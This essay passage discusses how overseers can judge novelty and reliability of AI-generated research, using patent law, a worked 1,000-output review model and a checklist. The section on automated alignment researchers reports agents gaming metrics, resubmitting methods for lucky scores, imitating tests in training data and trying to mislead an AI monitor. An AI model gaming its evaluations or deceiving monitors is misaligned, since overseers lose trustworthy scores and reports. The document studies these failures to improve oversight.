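Patent offices have the opposite weakness, in that they search for earlier work but rarely find out whether an invention works. Rai, in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, explains that US law requires an invention to have a "credible" use, but the examiner has to prove that the use isn't credible. In practice, the requirement excludes little more than perpetual motion machines and other devices that contradict known science. The examiners' manual describes rejections on this ground as rare.

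Applicants don't even have to build the invention, so the angler could patent the light-up lure without putting one in water. They can also include "prophetic examples", which describe experiments nobody has carried out. Janet Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette discussed the problems these cause in a 2019 article in *Science*. A reader who mistakes a prophetic example for a real experiment will think the invention has much more support than it does.

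The case for this leniency is that a young company may need a patent to raise money for its experiments, and investors can look more closely before they pay. But early patents can reward people who file quickly over people who do careful research. Rai argues that AI makes this problem more urgent, because it can produce untested ideas cheaply and in huge numbers.

The law is stricter about claims that go far beyond what the inventor has done. The company Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that help lower cholesterol by blocking a certain protein, but it claimed every antibody that works the same way, possibly millions more. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held the patent invalid because finding the others would still take painstaking experiments. An overseer could likewise accept an AI system's claim only for the cases the system has tested or can explain how to produce reliably.

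Untested ideas can also lead to false rejections. Under US law, a chemical structure in a long published list can prevent a later patent on that chemical, even if nobody has made it. If overseers treated AI predictions the same way, the first laboratory to make one of GNoME's predicted crystals would get no credit for novelty. Rai proposes holding earlier documents, as well as patents, to a higher standard of reliability. An overseer could record separately who predicted a result and who first showed it was true.

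### When the overseer can measure the result

Some AI research can be tested directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Public tests already existed for all ten, so they could show whether the agents' methods worked without anyone having to judge whether the methods looked promising.

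Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. A method could score well overall only if it improved the results on every test, and the program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

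The best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents never saw. The gains remained when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents could optimize only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the variety of tests seems to have been essential.

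For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from repeated attempts and the researchers couldn't. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the researchers 20 percent. These figures seem to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea, which makes the difference look larger than it would between the best of each.

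Chen and colleagues found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the test in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. An AI monitor did the initial search and may have missed some cases.

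Direct measurement removes much of the uncertainty that a patent examiner faces. The overseer doesn't have to predict whether a method will work, and a reviewer short of time can't just assume that it does. But the tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to include. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to research whose success is harder to measure, such as deciding which safety proposals are worth pursuing. Models have done poorly at that task on the TASTE benchmark.

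Even a good test needs someone to watch how agents use it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs by a team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization. In one fairly successful run, a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. The team found out only when it analyzed the logs. In another run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the metric could no longer tell a good method from a better one. A developer should keep some tests hidden, limit how often agents can submit the same method, and read a random sample of the logs even when the scores look good.

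## A full review procedure worked through with numbers

The steps of a review affect one another. An old result that the search misses takes up reviewers' time later, and an audit of accepted outputs can't find a good one that a reviewer rejected. A numerical example helps show where the mistakes come from and which improvements are worth making.

### One thousand outputs

Suppose an AI discovery system submits 1,000 outputs, and a machine has already checked that they are correct. The overseer has to decide which ones are new and not obvious. Every input below is an assumption.

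- 300 outputs are good, 500 are already in the literature, and 200 are new but obvious.
- A one-hour search finds half of the old outputs and never flags a new one by mistake.
- A half-hour obviousness review accepts 80 percent of the good outputs and 40 percent of the obvious ones. It also accepts 80 percent of the old outputs that the search missed, because they look just like good ones to a reviewer who doesn't know the source.
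- The overseer then spends another hour searching for each accepted output.
- Finally, auditors who are always right spend eight hours on each of 60 accepted outputs.

In the table, "bad" means old or obvious.

| Stage | Good | Old | Obvious | Total remaining | Share bad | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 300 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 | 70% | – |
| First search | 300 | 250 | 200 | 750 | 60% | 1,000 |
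| Obviousness review | 240 | 200 | 80 | 520 | 54% | 375 |
| Second search, if its errors are independent | 240 | 100 | 80 | 420 | 43% | 520 |
| Second search, if it repeats much of the first | 240 | 150 | 80 | 470 | 49% | 520 |
| Audit of 60 accepted outputs | – | – | – | – | – | 480 |

The whole review takes 2,375 hours, and nearly half of the accepted outputs are still bad if the second search repeats much of the first.

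In that case, the example assumes that the second search finds only a quarter of the remaining old outputs. A trial by the world's five largest patent offices gives some idea of whether this is reasonable. For each of 468 international applications, one office searched for relevant documents and sent its report to examiners at the other offices, who could add to it. According to the European Patent Office's *IP5 PCT Collaborative Search and Examination* (2022), the share of reports that listed only harmless background documents fell by about 4 points from 12.8 percent, so the other examiners found something potentially damaging in roughly three in ten of the reports that had looked clean.

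That is close to a quarter, but several examiners contributed to each report, and applicants chose which applications to enter. Some of the clean-looking applications were presumably new, so the examiners may have caught more than three in ten of those that weren't. The European Patent Office warns that additional citations don't necessarily mean a better search.

If the true share of bad outputs is 49 percent, the audit will find about 29 bad outputs among the 60. The standard error of its estimate is

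√(0.49 × 0.51 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 36 and 62 percent. This is enough to show that the procedure is nowhere near an error rate of 10 percent, but not enough to show whether the second search was independent of the first. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 280 audits and over 2,200 hours. To compare two search methods, it would be much cheaper to run both on outputs that the overseer knows are old.

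The audit also can't detect the 60 good outputs that the obviousness review rejected. That review rejected 230 outputs in total, so about one in four of its rejections is a mistake. Auditing a random 30 of the 230 would take 240 hours and find about eight good outputs. Auditing the first search's rejections would find none, since the example assumes that the search never flags a new output.

### How realistic the starting numbers are

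*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) reports on AI agents that looked for open questions in 1,433 mathematics papers and tried to answer them. The agents recorded 228 claimed solutions or counterexamples and found existing answers to another 256 questions, so about half of these questions had already been answered. Some of the 228 results may not be new either, because the agents' literature searches weren't exhaustive. People had also reviewed 41 other outputs, and 10 failed, so an overseer without machine-checked proofs has to allow for wrong results too.

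A project at Google DeepMind had a much lower success rate. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 Erdős problems to an AI agent called Aletheia, whose built-in checker judged 212 answers potentially correct. Of the 200 that mathematicians could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. The other 13 were the solutions mentioned earlier, and only five of those seemed new. The team's experts thought that none of the five was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

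Aletheia made these attempts in December 2025, and newer systems have solved much harder problems, so 300 good outputs in 1,000 may not be too optimistic now. But the result depends heavily on how many outputs are good. If only 100 were good, 650 were old and 250 were obvious, the same procedure would accept 375 outputs, 79 percent of them bad.

### Which change helps most

The overseer could improve the search, ask reviewers to predict the solution before they see it (forecast-first review), or reduce the number of submissions. The comparison of these options starts from the version in which the second search finds only a quarter of the remaining old outputs, and it uses the following assumptions.

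- With better tools, the first search finds 75 percent of the old outputs in the same hour.
- Forecast-first review takes two hours. It accepts 90 percent of the good outputs and of the undetected old ones, but only 20 percent of the obvious ones.
- A limit halves the number of submissions to 500. Either the developer chooses them at random, or the submitters choose and send in 240 good outputs, 180 old ones and 80 obvious ones.

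| Change | Accepted | Bad | Share bad | Good outputs lost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 470 | 230 | 49% | 60 | 2,375 |
| Better first search | 395 | 155 | 39% | 60 | 2,213 |
| Forecast-first review | 479 | 209 | 44% | 30 | 3,515 |
| Half the submissions, at random | 235 | 115 | 49% | 180 | 1,428 |
| Half the submissions, chosen by submitters | 278 | 86 | 31% | 108 | 1,481 |

Better search helps most if the overseer doesn't want to lose more good outputs. It also saves time because fewer old outputs reach the later steps. Even if better search took an extra hour per output, the total would be 3,213 hours, still less than with forecast-first review.

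Forecast-first review is the only change that saves good outputs from rejection. It makes reviewers less likely to dismiss ideas as obvious, so they also accept more old ideas that look new. The two improvements therefore work better together.

This ranking depends on old outputs outnumbering obvious ones. If 200 outputs were old and 500 were obvious, 49 percent of accepted outputs would be bad with better search, compared with 38 percent with forecast-first review. An overseer should find out which kind of bad output is more common before deciding what to improve.

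Choosing half the submissions at random doesn't change the share of bad outputs, but it frees about 950 hours, more than enough for forecast-first review of the rest. If submitters can tell which of their outputs are weak, a limit on submissions reduces the share to 31 percent, the lowest in the table. But they would hold back 60 good outputs, and reviewers would reject another 48 good ones.

Preprint servers have tried different ways to reduce submissions. The social science server SocArXiv turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators and give SocArXiv time to write a policy. Such a pause works much like a random cut, because it depends on a paper's topic instead of its quality.

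arXiv has threatened authors with a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output. The evidence has to be unmistakable, such as citations to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). This gives authors a reason to check their papers before submitting them. But a tidy paper with real references would pass even if its main result were decades old.

With better search, forecast-first review and submitters' choice together, the overseer would accept 216 good outputs and about 46 bad ones, and spend 1,983 hours. That is less time than the original procedure took, but about 18 percent of the accepted outputs would still be bad.

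### The procedure as a checklist

The following steps cover one output from submission to audit. Different people should do the third and fourth steps, because the searcher has to know the claim and the forecasters must not know it.

1. State the claim. Someone writes down exactly what the output is supposed to establish, including its conditions and whether it solves the whole problem or only part of it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which describes a procedure for checking AI-produced results, recommends stopping when the checked statement differs critically from this claim, until a person decides what to do. Even an accurate copy of a problem can be wrong. Aletheia solved one Erdős problem as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then pointed out that the printed version wasn't what he had intended. *Warning sign:* the wording changes after the search begins, or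 two reviewers describe the claim differently.

2. Set the stakes and hours. The overseer decides which uses acceptance would permit, assigns review time accordingly and keeps some in reserve. *Warning sign:* almost every output gets the same number of hours, or most of the serious mistakes turn up in outputs that the overseer had classed as low-stakes.

3. Search. The searcher tries several descriptions of the claim and records the sources, the search terms and the closest earlier result. Readers also need to know how complete the search was. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalog of new techniques in OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts, states that its novelty verdicts are based on incomplete literature searches. *Warning sign:* the number of new results keeps falling as people look further. The Aletheia team once counted nine new solutions, but further checking reduced this to five.

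4. Record forecasts. Reviewers who know only the problem and the earlier work write down what they would try and how likely it is to succeed. They can't change these forecasts later. *Warning sign:* the forecasts are so vague that they would fit almost any output, or so accurate that the problem statement probably gave the answer away.

5. Reveal and judge. The reviewers read the output, compare it with their forecasts and give written reasons for accepting or rejecting it. *Warning sign:* they often call outputs obvious that none of them predicted, or they accept more outputs when the queue is long.

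6. Obtain an independent opinion. A second reviewer judges the output without seeing the first verdict. A different kind of reviewer is especially useful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For high-stakes outputs, the overseer could also arrange a debate between two AI systems. *Warning sign:* the second reviewer almost never disagrees with the first, even about outputs with deliberately planted flaws.

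7. Accept provisionally. The overseer labels the output as provisional, lists its permitted uses and records everything that depends on it. *Warning sign:* provisional results increasingly rely on one another, so that one mistake could affect many of them.

8. Invite challenge. The overseer publishes the claim and the search record where possible, and pays outsiders to look for flaws. *Warning sign:* nobody submits a challenge, or reports pile up unread.

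9. Audit. Someone outside the review team checks random samples of both acceptances and rejections, including some planted cases. *Warning sign:* the audits find fewer errors while outside challengers find as many as before, or the errors stay uncorrected after the audit.

OpenAI's October release shows why reviewers should record what depends on each result. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

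A much more prominent result in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that the proof depended on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If each of the three proofs has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The overseer should therefore treat the final result as less certain than if it depended on its own proof alone.

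People also find earlier work after the fact often enough to justify provisional acceptance. *From Solvers to Research* cites a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. It lists about 60 results for which AI did most of the work and nobody has found comparable earlier literature. For about 25 similar results, someone later found such literature. The first group will probably shrink as people keep looking.

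### When acceptance can't be undone

Some uses of an output cannot be undone, such as publishing instructions for making a dangerous compound or releasing a model whose weights anyone can download. In these cases, a challenge or audit after acceptance would come too late to prevent the harm.

The overseer should first ask whether a reversible step would be enough. For example, a developer that trains a model with a new technique can keep the previous version and test the new one internally before releasing it. The ordinary procedure can then continue while the developer learns more.

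If the decision is final, the overseer needs a stricter standard. The overseer can use the rule for withdrawing an accepted result, but replace the harm of withdrawing a sound result with the benefit of accepting a good output. If accepting a bad output does nine times as much harm as accepting a good one does good, the chance that an output is bad must be below 10 percent. In the original example that chance is 49 percent, so the overseer shouldn't accept any of the 470 outputs for such a use without further checks.

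Suppose an additional eight-hour check passes 90 percent of good outputs and 30 percent of bad ones. Of the 240 good and 230 bad outputs, 216 good and 69 bad would pass, so 24 percent of the outputs that passed would be bad. After a second, independent check, about 194 good and 21 bad outputs would remain, and the bad share would fall to just below 10 percent.

The two checks would take about 6,040 hours and reject another 46 good outputs, bringing the total lost to 106. The overseer should therefore run them only on outputs that someone wants to use irreversibly. If there were 20 of these, drawn at random from the 470, the checks would take about 260 hours.

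The second check has to catch mistakes that the first one misses. If it passed 60 percent of the bad outputs that the first check missed, about 18 percent of the remaining outputs would be bad, well above the limit.

Several steps in the checklist also change. The overseer should invite challenges before deciding instead of afterward. If publication would be harmful, the challengers must work confidentially. The audit should also come first, so the overseer knows how often these reviewers have been wrong about similar outputs. If reviewers still disagree or can't reach a verdict, the overseer should withhold acceptance.

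A deadline given as the reason to skip a check is a warning sign, especially if the person giving it benefits from acceptance. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If the output is an effective treatment for a deadly disease, patients may die while reviewers prepare a third check. The overseer should stop checking when further delay is expected to do more harm than another check would prevent.
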